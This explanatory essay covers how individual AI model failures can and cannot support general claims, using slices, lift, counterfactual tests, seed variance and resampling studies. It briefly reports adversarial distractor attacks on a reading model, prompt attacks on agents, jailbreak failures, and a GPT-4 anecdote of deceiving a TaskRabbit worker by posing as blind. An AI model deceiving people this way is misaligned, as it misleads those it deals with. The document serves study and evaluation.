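# What individual model failures can and cannot show about a model

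## What it means for individual failures to add up

Error analysis is the study of an AI model's wrong outputs. Developers use it to find out what to repair, and auditors use it to find out where a model is unreliable. Usually, someone starts with a single wrong answer, works out how it came about, and then draws a conclusion about the model, such as that it is weak at division or error-prone on long documents. Such a conclusion is useful because it also covers inputs nobody has tried yet, but that also makes it easy to get wrong.

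In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave a grade-school arithmetic problem to the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. The problem asks how many 6-seat buses a school needs for a trip if it has 67 classrooms with 66 students in each. The 4,422 students fill exactly 737 buses. The model computed 737 correctly, but then added that there is no such thing as a fraction of a bus and rounded up to 738.

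The model's written working supports reasonably well the claim that Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this question wrong because it rounded up a number that was already whole. It hardly bears on the similar-sounding claim that Claude 3.5 Sonnet rounds up whole numbers when it divides, because the same slip could come from a model that makes it on every division problem, on one in five, or only on this one.

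To find out which, Vendrow and colleagues had to collect new evidence. They had a second case, a problem about dog food where the model divided 550 cups by 110, got 5 bags, and answered 6. The correct answers to the dog food and bus questions both have few divisors (5 is prime, and 737 is 11 times 67), so they guessed that this mattered. They wrote simple one-division problems with varied numbers and excluded the cases where the model got the division itself wrong. When the correct answer was prime, the model wrongly rounded up 20% of the time, and it did so less often as the number of divisors grew. This pattern is weaker and odder than the bus question suggests, and even when the correct answer was prime, the model usually didn't make this mistake.

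In another example, Vendrow and colleagues asked models which of two events in a passage happened second, the Russian blockade of Azov or the Treaty of Constantinople. Nine models answered with the blockade, after working out in writing that it came first. The explanation of the error is practically the same in all nine cases. The researchers then built 100 new questions of the same form. Three of the models got more than 85% of them wrong, where guessing would get half right. Many other models had error rates of 25% or more, and some had no trouble with the format. Nobody could have predicted these differences from the Azov answers alone.

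### Terms

A *failure* is an output that a stated rule or judge counts as wrong or harmful. The rule is worth checking before the model. Vendrow and colleagues rechecked fifteen benchmarks (standard question sets for measuring models) and found that about 75% of models' errors on one of them, a set of arithmetic word problems called SVAMP, were on badly written or mislabelled questions. In one question, Jake brings 6 balloons to the park and buys 3 more there, and the official answer for how many he brought is 9. A model that answers 6 fails by the rule only because the official answer is wrong, so the failure isn't evidence of a flaw in the model.

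A *case explanation* explains why one particular failure happened. A *general claim* describes how a model behaves across a class of inputs, including inputs not yet seen. The class is usually a *slice*, a subset of inputs that share a property that can be stated in words. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* describes some models trained to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays that relied on the presence of a chest drain, a device doctors use in treatment. The models often missed collapsed lungs in the slice of X-rays without a drain, where a miss could be fatal to the patient.

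Three numbers describe a slice. Its *error rate* is the share of its inputs that the model gets wrong. Its *lift*, as Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) define it in *Measurement Under Selection*, is the error rate inside the slice minus the error rate outside. Its *coverage* is the share of all the model's errors that fall inside it. To decide which weak spots are worth warning users about, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, required both high coverage and frequent errors inside the slice. High coverage alone isn't enough, because a label like "complex problem solving" can take in a large part of a model's errors and a large part of its correct answers too.

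### A thousand answers

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 100 of them are wrong. Of those 100, 60 had long inputs. To judge whether the model struggles with long inputs, we also need to know how many of the 1,000 inputs were long, and we can't learn that from the wrong answers alone.

| | 600 inputs were long | 200 inputs were long | 800 inputs were long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on long inputs | 60 of 600 (10%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 60 of 800 (7.5%) |
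| Errors on short inputs | 40 of 400 (10%) | 40 of 800 (5%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Lift of long inputs | 0 | +25 points | −12.5 points |
| Coverage of long inputs | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 inputs and 60% of its wrong answers are on long ones. The effect of length depends on how many of the inputs were long, even if the wrong answers are identical. If 600 were long, the error rate is the same for long and short inputs. If 200 were long, the model is six times as likely to fail on a long input as on a short one. If 800 were long, it does better on long inputs, even though most of its errors are on them.

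The general relation is short. Let *e* be the overall error rate, *c* the coverage of the slice and *s* the share of all inputs that lie in the slice. The error rate inside is *ce/s* and the rate outside is *(1 − c)e/(1 − s)*, and subtracting gives

lift = *e(c − s) / (s(1 − s))*.

Lift is zero exactly when *c*, the slice's share of the errors, equals *s*, its share of the inputs. Reading failures is enough to find *c*, but finding *s* requires counting the successes too.

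Real data can look much like the column with no lift. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) examines a collection of attacks on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools. In 84.9% of the runs where an attack succeeded, the harmful content had reached the agent through a response from a service, and in the rest through local files. But 84.6% of the tasks delivered the content through a service response to begin with, so the 84.9% figure does not by itself show where agents are vulnerable. After adjustment, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, which is consistent with an effect in either direction or with none.

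Comparing failures with successes can also change which pattern looks important. Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, labelled the runs of an agent built on Google's Gemini 3 Flash that diagnoses faults in computer systems. The agent repeated steps in 71% of its failed runs and checked its work incorrectly in 66%. It also repeated steps in 59% of its successful runs, but checked its work incorrectly in only 14%. Incorrect checking is therefore a much better sign that a run has failed, even though repetition was more common among the failures.

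### From a pattern to a cause

Even when the lift is large, the pattern may not recur on new inputs, and the shared property may not be what causes the errors.

Researchers check whether a pattern holds on new inputs by testing it on a *holdout set*, which is a set of examples they kept aside and did not use to find the pattern. This separation must be strict because it is easy to break without noticing. In *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development*, Patterson, South and colleagues (2026) describe a developer who trusts a term as a good predictor because it works on the test examples, or who tries many settings and keeps whichever scores best there. Accuracy on new data will then be much lower. They advise against even looking at the test set during development.

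A *counterfactual test* can show whether the property causes the errors, by changing only the suspected cause and checking whether the output changes. Long inputs might also contain more tables, for instance, and a tester could separate the two by padding short, table-free inputs with irrelevant text. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an example by Chen and colleagues, who took wrong claims in a model's reasoning and moved them, unchanged, into messages attributed to a user, a tool or a memory. The models then explicitly corrected the claims more often, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Since the text stayed the same, the attribution must account for the difference.

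It is hard to change only the suspected cause when a system runs for many steps. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the state of a simulated task at 24 points and restarted it from each. The restarted copies agreed with one another at all 24 points, but they departed from the original run at 9 points when tools failed 5% of the time and at 20 points when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had left out the position of a random-number stream, and restoring that position removed every discrepancy. Without comparing unchanged restarts with the original run, a tester could mistake an effect of the restart for an effect of the suspected cause.

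### Four ways of failing to add up

Explanations of several individual failures may not support a general claim about the model. The explanations may be wrong, the causes may differ from case to case, the way the cases were chosen may have produced the pattern, or the pattern may be real but small.

Explanations of long, tangled failures are often wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failed runs from 127 systems in which several agents work together. They defined the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. Three experts spent about 84 hours reading the logs to find those steps, and each was unsure of between 15% and 30% of the labels. The best automated methods, using models of the time, identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the exact step 14.2% of the time.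 Those models are now old, but *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) still describes language-model judges as potentially unreliable over long runs and human labels as often ambiguous. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for systems of several agents, judges given the same inputs and definitions of failure often agreed on whether a run had succeeded but disagreed on the type of failure.

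Reading more cases does not necessarily cancel out such mistakes. A judge who favours one category will keep finding it, and the resulting count will reflect the judge's preference. Pakhomov and Nijkamp go further and argue that a label based on a finished *transcript* (the full record of a model's inputs, outputs and actions in one session) cannot separate a cause from something that merely occurred alongside the failure. They call for rerunning the case with the suspected cause changed. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) does roughly this. It has the agent decide one step again, lets the run continue, and measures how the distribution of outcomes changes. So far it has been validated on synthetic cases with known causes, so its accuracy on real failures is still unknown.

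Failures may each have a correct explanation and still have no cause in common. Patterson and colleagues, who build systems that extract facts from medical records, separate *systematic* errors from random ones. Systematic errors share a cause. If a system's dictionary lacks a term, the system will miss that term everywhere, and adding one entry fixes all those failures. The other errors have separate causes, such as a novel misspelling or a highly ambiguous phrase. *Scattered* is a better word for them than random, since each may have a good explanation that doesn't apply to the others. Fixing them one at a time means adding special cases until the system gets worse somewhere else.

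Language models complicate this division. Patterson and colleagues put invented content, which has no basis in the source text, in its own category because they argue that neither a missing rule nor an unusual input causes it. That conclusion may be premature. They also recommend testing whether errors vary with prompt wording, input length or type of concept, and if inventions clustered on long inputs, they would be systematic in the sense that matters for a general claim.

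Selection can create a pattern where none exists, because researchers see cases that are striking or that somebody went looking for. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) discusses a famous report that GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, tried to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit and deceived the worker by posing as a blind person. Retellings often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model. The paper's title refers to the ape-language studies of the 1970s, which collected impressive moments, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" at a swan, without recording how often apes produced meaningless combinations. The excitement faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace documented every interaction with his own chimpanzee and tallied the results. Summerfield and colleagues accept that an anecdote can show what a model is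 able to do, but they want a rate and a description of the circumstances for any claim about its tendencies. They also fault studies that lack proper control conditions. Choosing the property after seeing the errors is a subtler form of selection, since a search through enough properties will turn up a high lift by chance.

A pattern can survive all of this and still account for few of a model's errors. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 inputs contained a table, and that the model got 8 of those 10 wrong. The error rate is 80% inside the slice and about 9% outside, a lift of about 71 points, which is far larger than any in the table above. But coverage is only 8%, so a perfect repair would leave 92 of the 100 errors. Similarly, when Stringham and colleagues sorted GPT-4o's errors on school mathematics by skill, the one skill that met their threshold accounted for 11.2% of the errors. A user who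 works with tables every day should still hear about the table problem. The general claim that this model fails on tables is sound, but tables are not the reason for most of its errors.

### The cases

Ten cases follow. The first, a reading comprehension model, shows what happens when analysts study errors without successes. The second uses retrained and resampled models to consider whether a failure belongs to the model or to one run of it. The third and fourth cover whether people can name what a group of misclassified photographs has in common, and whether language models can do the same when they write failure categories. The fifth is a statistical check of which proposed patterns are more than chance. The sixth concerns a circuit, a small part of a neural network proposed as the mechanism of one behaviour, and whether an account of a model's correct answers also explains its mistakes.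 The seventh is about why a web agent acts on page elements that do not exist. The eighth considers whether hospital reviews, which have long traced single incidents to underlying causes, prevent the next incident, and the ninth considers a similar question for an AI developer through two reviews at Anthropic. The last is about how much a limited audit can establish about harmful outputs too rare to appear in it.

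## Errors of a reading comprehension model, examined without its successes

BiDAF is a small neural network that answers questions about a paragraph of text by picking out a stretch of words, or *span*, from the paragraph. For each word, it estimates the probability that the answer starts there and the probability that it ends there, and it returns the span whose start and end probabilities have the highest product. In *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (2016), Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues trained it on SQuAD, a collection of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which every correct answer is a span of the paragraph. An answer is an *exact match* if it is identical to one that a person gave. A softer score, F1, gives partial credit for overlapping words.

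Seo and colleagues picked 50 of BiDAF's wrong answers at random and sorted them by hand. Half had imprecise boundaries, such as "1 to 7" where the official answer is "articles 1 to 7". They attributed 28% to complicated or ambiguous syntax, 14% to paraphrase and 4% to a lack of outside knowledge. Questions that need several sentences accounted for 2%, or one error, as did mistakes in splitting the text into words.

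Samples of this size were normal. *Errudite* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) surveyed ten papers with such analyses and found that researchers had read between 50 and 200 errors per paper, or 85.5 on average. This was often less than 5% of the model's errors. The precision of a random sample depends mostly on how many errors are in it, so the low percentage is not itself a problem. If 25 of 50 errors have imprecise boundaries, the true share probably lies between about 36% and 64%, whether the model made 3,000 errors or 300,000. Reading more errors would narrow that range, but it would not show how often the model gets similar questions right, which turned out to matter a lot for one popular theory about BiDAF.

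### The distractor hypothesis

One SQuAD question asks who created the 2005 theme for Doctor Who. According to the paragraph, John Debney created a new arrangement of Ron Grainer's original theme in 1996, and Murray Gold provided another for the series' return in 2005. BiDAF answered John Debney.

A natural case explanation is that BiDAF correctly looked for a person but picked the wrong one, because the paragraph names several. Wu and colleagues call the other names *distractors*. The matching general claim, the distractor hypothesis, is that BiDAF is good at finding the type of thing a question asks for but often returns the wrong item of that type. Four of the ten experts in their user study independently came up with the same idea about numbers. Other explanations also fit the Doctor Who error. For instance, answering the question requires combining information from two sentences, and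 this may have been the difficulty instead of, or as well as, the extra names.

Wu and colleagues built a tool, Errudite, with a small query language that turns such ideas into exact filters over all of a model's answers. Their filter for the distractor hypothesis has four conditions:

- The correct answer is an entity, meaning a name, date, number or similar item that software can label automatically.
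- The paragraph contains more words of that entity type than the correct answer does.
- BiDAF's answer has the same entity type as the correct answer.
- BiDAF's answer has no words in common with the correct answer.

The filter returned 192 errors, or 5.7% of BiDAF's errors on the SQuAD validation set, and they all look like the Doctor Who one. Someone who read only errors could stop here, but applying the same conditions one at a time to right and wrong answers together gives a different impression.

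| Questions included | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|
| All questions | 68% |
| The correct answer is an entity | 80% |
| The correct answer is an entity and the paragraph has a distractor | 79% |
| As above, and BiDAF's answer has the right entity type | 88% |

BiDAF answers about four in five questions correctly when there is a distractor, which is better than its accuracy on SQuAD as a whole. The participants who had believed the hypothesis rejected or revised it after they built similar groups.

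Two of these comparisons are weaker than they look. The 79% is for entity questions with a distractor, which are a subset of the entity questions behind the 80%, and Wu and colleagues don't give the accuracy on those without one, which is needed to calculate lift. If half of the entity questions had distractors, accuracy on the rest would be 81%, and distractors would hardly matter. If 90% had them, accuracy on the rest would be 89%, and the error rate would be 10 points higher with a distractor than without. The rise to 88% is partly automatic, because exactly correct answers always have the right type, so requiring the right type removes only wrong answers. The rise does imply that roughly half of BiDAF's errors on questions with distractors are answers of the wrong type, which the distractor hypothesis can't explain.

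Earlier evidence also indicates that distractors do some harm. In *Systematic Error Analysis of the Stanford Question Answering Dataset*, Rondeau and Hazen (2018) compared the answers of six models, including two versions of BiDAF, and called a question easy if all six gave an exact match. Questions with entity answers were easy 72% of the time, against 44% for the others. But among the entity questions, the share of easy ones fell as the number of entities in the paragraph of the same type as the answer rose. The effect was modest. Given one easy entity question and one that wasn't easy, choosing the one with fewer competing entities would identify the easy one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

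So BiDAF does not usually, or even often, fail when the paragraph contains another name of the right type. Such names probably do make a question somewhat harder.

### Removing the distractor

As a counterfactual test, Wu and colleagues took all 192 errors, replaced BiDAF's wrong answer in each paragraph with the symbol "#", and ran the model again. In the Doctor Who paragraph, for example, "John Debney" became "#".

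BiDAF switched to the correct answer in 91 cases (reported as 48%). In another 56 (29%) it switched to a different wrong answer, almost always another distractor of the same type. In the remaining 45 (23%) it returned the same span as before, even though the span now contained a meaningless symbol. Something other than the name must have led BiDAF to that span.

Distractors therefore seem to cause many of these errors, but the general claim is still false. The test covers only BiDAF's failures and checks whether they would still have happened without the distractor, while the general claim covers every question with a distractor, including those BiDAF answers correctly. Suppose 3,000 questions had a distractor, which is possible given that Rondeau and Hazen counted 4,353 questions with entity answers among the 10,570 in the set. The 192 errors would then be 6.4% of the 3,000, and the 91 that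 the edit corrected would be 3%. BiDAF would have avoided this mistake on the other 2,808.

The edit is also not a clean test of the hypothesis. BiDAF always returns its highest-scoring span, so deleting a wrong answer lets the runner-up replace it, whatever caused the error. The hypothesis attributes the error specifically to the shared type. One could check this by deleting wrong answers of a different type from the correct answer and counting how many of those errors disappear. If about half did too, distractors would be no different from other wrong answers in this respect. Wu and colleagues report no such control.

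The words around the distractor are another plausible cause. Rondeau and Hazen concluded that the six models behaved roughly as if they found every span of an acceptable type and then returned the one with the most words from the question nearby. The Doctor Who error fits this description well, since the sentence about John Debney contains "created", "theme" and "Doctor Who".

Counterfactual tests can also weaken explanations that look certain. BiDAF answered "1641-1679" instead of "1679" when asked what year the chemist John Mayow died. Seo and colleagues had used this as their example of a preprocessing mistake. The software treated the two years as a single word, and BiDAF couldn't return part of a word. Wu and colleagues found 26 errors where the correct answer was part of a longer word in this way. In 13 of them, they could put spaces around the dash, which made the correct answer available.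 BiDAF then got 4 right, gave the same answer as before in 5, and gave a new wrong answer in 4. The preprocessing had made a correct answer impossible in all 13 cases, but fixing it was not enough in 9 of them.

### Distractors written on purpose

How serious the weakness is depends on which inputs the claim covers. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) wrote distractors deliberately. They altered the key words of a question, invented an answer of the right type, combined the two into a statement and added it to the end of the paragraph. One question asks which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. After they added a sentence saying that quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV, a version of BiDAF changed its answer from John Elway to Jeff Dean.

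On 1,000 randomly chosen questions, one added sentence cut BiDAF's F1 from 75.5 to 45.7. When Jia and Liang tried up to five sentences per question and kept the most damaging one, F1 fell to 34.3. People's F1 dropped much less with one added sentence, from 92.6 to 89.2.

These results are consistent with the 79% accuracy on ordinary paragraphs with distractors. An ordinary paragraph happens to mention another person or date, whereas the added sentences imitate the question almost word for word. "Other names mislead BiDAF" could describe the errors on both kinds of paragraph, but the problem is serious only with the added sentences. This matters when deciding whether to use the model, because an opponent who can edit the text can add such sentences at will.

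Jia and Liang also tried to fix the weakness by training BiDAF on paragraphs with such sentences. Its F1 on the original attack rose from 34.8 to 70.4. But when they moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different invented answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2, compared with 34.3 for the model without the extra training. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence of a paragraph and a few fake answers it had seen in training.

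### Ten experts and one category

Another problem with sorting errors by hand is that people mean different things by the same category. Wu and colleagues recruited four graduate students and six industry researchers or engineers for a user study, each of whom had built one to six reading comprehension models. In a 90-minute session, they used Errudite to reproduce categories from Seo and colleagues' analysis across the whole validation set, then explored BiDAF's behaviour freely.

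Participants were most confident about imprecise answer boundaries, and on average rated how well their own version of the category matched the published description at 4.8 out of 5. Yet their versions covered between 13.8% and 45.2% of BiDAF's errors. One participant counted any answer that was off by at most two words at either end, which covered 22.1% of the errors. Another counted inexact answers with an F1 above 0.7, which covered 13.8%. The two also disagreed about whether an answer's position in the paragraph mattered or only its text. Both definitions are reasonable, but both give percentages far below the 50% in the original sample.

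For questions that need several sentences, the participants' groups averaged 13.5% of errors, compared with one error in 50 in the original. Sampling luck is unlikely to explain the gap, because if the true share were 13.5%, a random sample of 50 would contain one such error or none less than 1% of the time. The participants found this category underspecified and had similar trouble with "paraphrase". Some thought "paraphrase" meant that the question and the passage express the same thing in different words, and others thought it meant that BiDAF's answer rewords the correct one. Six of the ten disagreed with Seo and colleagues' published example.

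Some of the spread may come from participants using an unfamiliar tool in a short session. They also defined groups of errors rather than labeling the same errors one by one, so it isn't clear how often two of them would disagree about a particular error. Still, a figure such as "50% boundary errors" means little without an exact definition, whether a person or a language model sorts the errors.

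In the free exploration, participants reported about two findings each and rated Errudite much easier than their usual methods. There was no comparison group, and the ratings don't show that the findings were right. In one of the more careful investigations, a participant studied "why" questions, which BiDAF tended to answer with spans that were too long. The participant reworded 151 of these questions to begin "What is the reason that". The new wording did affect length, shortening 46 answers and lengthening 6, but only 19 answers scored better than before.

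### Three principles and their costs

Wu and colleagues recommend defining a suspected cause precisely, checking it against all relevant answers, including the correct ones, and testing it by changing the input. Each step takes more work than reading 50 errors.

Replacing "long questions" with "questions of more than 20 words" makes the definition precise, so anyone who applies it gets the same group. This is easy for length but hard for something like paraphrase, which the participants couldn't agree how to define even in words. A precise definition also isn't necessarily correct, since the two boundary definitions above are both exact but give different answers. In a later dissertation, *Interactive AI Model Debugging and Correction*, Wu (2022) acknowledged that handwritten filters rely heavily on the user's expertise and are prone to human error, and warned that they can produce unrepresentative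 groups when used to check a dataset's quality.

Checking every answer requires software that can recognise the suspected property and judge whether each answer is right. Judging answers is simple on SQuAD because the correct answer is a known span. For systems that write free text, many different outputs can be correct, and a person may have to judge each one. Even on SQuAD, Rondeau and Hazen needed three to four weeks, mostly to come up with explanations and test them. They found that measures of how hard a passage is for people to read were almost useless for predicting which questions the models would get wrong, although an analyst who struggles with a passage might easily blame it for the model's error. Errudite reduces the labour, but Wu and colleagues released its graphical interface for only two tasks, so analysts with any other task have to write code.

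An analyst who changes an input must be able to rerun the model, and the edit must change only what is being tested. Several participants worried about side effects of their edits, and the participants as a group rated the rewriting feature 3.6 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 4.8 for the query language. The "#" test shows that the worry is justified. Without a control edit, which would have roughly doubled the work, it is hard to tell how much of the 48% is due to the distractors themselves.

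Many researchers don't do even the less laborious kind of analysis. In *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it*, van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues (2021) reviewed papers from three text generation conferences, held in 2010, 2015 and 2020. Of 71 papers that presented a system and could have included an error analysis, five did. They recommend that researchers who sort errors by hand use several annotators and measure how well the annotators agree. They also advise describing what is wrong with the text but not how the error came about, because nobody can reliably determine the cause from the output alone.

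## Errors that change when a model is retrained or resampled

A neural network's weights start at random values, and its training examples arrive in a random order. A *random seed* is a number that fixes these choices so that others can repeat them. Many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well, and the seed affects which one a run ends up with. An error may therefore come from one training run rather than from the design and data that all runs share. The BiDAF analyses in the previous section can't distinguish these causes because they don't compare retrained copies of the model.

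### Two copies of BERT

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. Developers *pretrain* it on a large amount of general text and then *fine-tune* it, or train it further, on examples of one task. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) repeated both steps many times with five sizes of BERT, from Mini to Large. Their main task was MNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither.

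Two copies of BERT-Base, the second-largest size, differed only in their fine-tuning seed. They disagreed on about 8% of instances (single test items), but their accuracies differed by only 0.1 percentage points. Out of 10,000 instances, that would be about 405 that only the first copy gets right and 395 that only the second does.

This makes it hard to learn what a larger model is worse at by comparing one BERT-Large with one BERT-Base. In that comparison, only BERT-Base was right on 4.5% of instances, and only BERT-Large was right on 7%. An analyst could write a plausible explanation for each instance in the 4.5%, but the same comparison between two separately trained copies of BERT-Base would turn up about 4%, and size can't explain any of those.

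### Errors that survive retraining

Zhong and colleagues therefore defined *instance accuracy*, which is how often models of a given size get a particular instance right, averaged over seeds. For instance *i* and size *s*,

Acc(*i*, *s*) = E[*c*(*i*, *s*)],

where *c* is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the expectation E covers both pretraining and fine-tuning seeds. To estimate it, they pretrained each size 10 times and fine-tuned each of the results 5 times, which gave 50 models per size.

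Even with 50 models, the larger size will look worse on some instances by chance. To estimate how many, the researchers built a random baseline. They put five of the pretrained small models and five of the large ones in one group, and the remaining five of each in another. Both groups have the same mix of sizes, so any gap between them on an instance is due to chance.

Large's instance accuracy was at least 40 points lower than Mini's on 4.22% of instances. A gap that big in the same direction appeared between the mixed groups on only 0.35%. The difference is 3.87%, so Large is worse than Mini on at least about 4% of instances, even though its overall accuracy is 10 points higher. This figure is a minimum because, on instances where Large is really at least as good as Mini, the mixed groups are at least as likely as the real comparison to show a false gap.

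An earlier version of the estimate gave 6%, but it treated all 50 models as independent. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy are not independent, so the stricter estimate merges each set of five into one. For Base and Large, the strict method leaves at least 1.2% of instances, compared with 4.5% in the naive comparison. With a single pair of models, there is no way to tell which instances are real cases and which are noise, and none of them was confirmed after a standard correction for testing many instances at once.

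The paper's variance figures also imply how often an ordinary error recurs. A BERT-Large model gets about 16% of instances wrong, and a second one trained from scratch with new seeds would get about 69% of those same instances wrong. Retraining would therefore remove nearly a third of the errors an analyst might explain and introduce different ones.

### Reading the errors that recur

Zhong and colleagues then read instances where Mini was almost always right and Large almost always wrong, with accuracies at least 90 points apart. They suspected that the official labels might be wrong and Large right. For each of three tasks, the first author judged the labels of 100 instances, some from this group and some ordinary, without knowing which were which.

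On MNLI, one author judged 66% of the labels in the suspicious group correct and 9% wrong, compared with 86% and 5% in the ordinary group. Most of the rest were debatable. The other two tasks gave similar results, and the second author reached the same conclusion when repeating the exercise. Bad labels explain some of these cases, but Mini really is better than Large on others.

Zhong and colleagues could not find an interpretable pattern in the correctly labelled cases. Each failure is unusually well established, since it recurs in nearly every copy of one model and almost never in another. But without a known shared property, the failures don't support a general claim about new inputs. The researchers suggest tagging instances with more information to look for a pattern that reading alone may have missed.

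### Newer models and other seeds

BERT is small and old, but later work has found similar effects. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025), Zhou, Savova and Wang fine-tuned a relative of BERT with five seeds. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the standard deviation of its accuracy was only 0.24 points, yet any two copies disagreed on about 5% of answers. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing the seed while fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model affected results more than any change of data or method the researchers tried. Chang, Kuo and colleagues compared 150 small language models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026). They found that a model's pretraining run mostly determines which harmful requests it fails to refuse, while its data strongly affects how often it fails.

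A claim about how often a kind of failure occurs can be sound even if the examples that prompted it disappear after retraining, because rates can be stable when individual errors aren't. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) compares rules for choosing which test cases to use when training models to write code. Under the strictest rule, 17.3% of a 32-billion-parameter model's attempts at hard problems exceeded resource limits, compared with 8.7% when training used all the tests. Each figure varied by only about one point across three seeds. Averaging can also reveal a pattern that single runs obscure. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), some measures of cognitive bias were near zero with one seed and much higher with another, but the averages over three seeds correlated strongly with the original model's scores.

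### Asking the same model again

The same language model can pass a prompt on one try and fail it on another, because language models usually draw each next word, or piece of a word, at random from a set of probabilities. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the draw is. Anyone can check for this variation by asking the same question again, whereas few people can retrain a large model.

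A prompt that fails with probability *p* passes *N* independent retries in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ. If a prompt fails 5% of the time, there is about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that 20 retries all pass, and a tester might then wrongly dismiss the original failure as a fluke.

| How often the prompt fails | Chance of no failure in 5 retries | In 20 retries | In 150 retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 1% | Almost zero |
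| 5% | 77% | 36% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 22% |

If a failure occurs 5% of the time, it takes 59 retries to have a 95% chance of seeing it again. Twenty retries without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 14%, with 95% confidence. Whether a lower rate matters depends on how people use the model. With 10,000 similar requests, a 5% failure rate would mean about 500 failures a day.

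*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) ran Qwen 2.5 7B, a small language model, five times on each of 5,694 prompts from a safety test. At least one answer was unsafe for 771 of the prompts. In a separate run with 150 answers per prompt, 764 of those 771 prompts produced at least one unsafe answer, as did 790 (16%) of the 4,923 prompts that had passed all five times.

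The overall share of unsafe answers barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%. Five answers per prompt were enough to measure how often the model fails overall, but they did not reveal about half of the prompts on which it can fail. Some of the 790 may be mistakes by the automated judge, which agreed with a human on only 80% of a sample of 200 answers. With 150 answers per prompt, even an occasional mistake by the judge can make a safe prompt look unsafe.

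In this test, the failures from the first run also helped predict the hidden failures on other prompts. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a classifier on the first run and used it to rank the prompts that had passed all five times. Of the tenth it ranked riskiest, 40.8% later failed, compared with 16% overall.

### Resampling and the choice of questions

A test score can change because the model answers the same questions differently or because the tester chooses different questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the first *prediction noise* and the second *data noise*, and measures both across many pairs of models. Their variances add up to the total variance.

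When two models answer the same questions, much of the data noise cancels out, because the same questions tend to be hard for similar models. The remaining noise is mostly prediction noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half of that from resampling. Because variance is the square of standard error, resampling typically accounted for at least four fifths of the total variance. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, Wang compared models trained from the same starting point and found that the ratio of the two standard errors was about one to six, so resampling accounted for about 97% of the total variance.

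These proportions depend on the temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise was larger than data noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2. The proportions describe differences between models. For a claim about one model, no second model cancels out the difficulty of the questions, and asking the same few questions many times can't show how the model does on others.

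Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model always choose the most likely next word, doesn't remove the noise either. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of agents on SWE-bench Verified. Scores based on a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run chosen, and the standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero. Runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text and then followed different strategies. A careful explanation of one failed run may therefore describe a strategy that the agent seldom uses.

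Scores on individual tasks can vary between runs far more than the average score does. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, a Qwen agent scored 0.80 on an expense reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another. A Doubao agent scored 0.10 in all three of its runs. Someone who saw only the Qwen agent's worst run would have concluded that the two agents were equally bad at this task.

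*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) took at least 30 answers per question and split models' error into *bias*, a consistent tendency towards a wrong answer, and *variance*, inconsistency between answers. Variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Question difficulty doesn't fully explain this, because when the researchers divided the answers to each question by length, the longer half was less consistent, although about equally accurate. The models tested are from 2025, but if the trend holds for current agents, single transcripts will be least informative for the long tasks where people most want an explanation.

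### Close variants of the same question

A failure that always recurs on one prompt may still be limited to that prompt. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models for reliability both on repeated runs of the same prompt and across similar prompts. The 544 prompts are meant to be easy for people. One task is to count the coffee mugs without steam at the front of a picture. The prompts form 136 families of four, in which the names, order or layout change but the skill and difficulty are supposed to stay the same.

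The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. A stricter score requires a model to answer all four prompts in a family correctly on each of four tries, for 16 correct answers in total. On that score, the same five models averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

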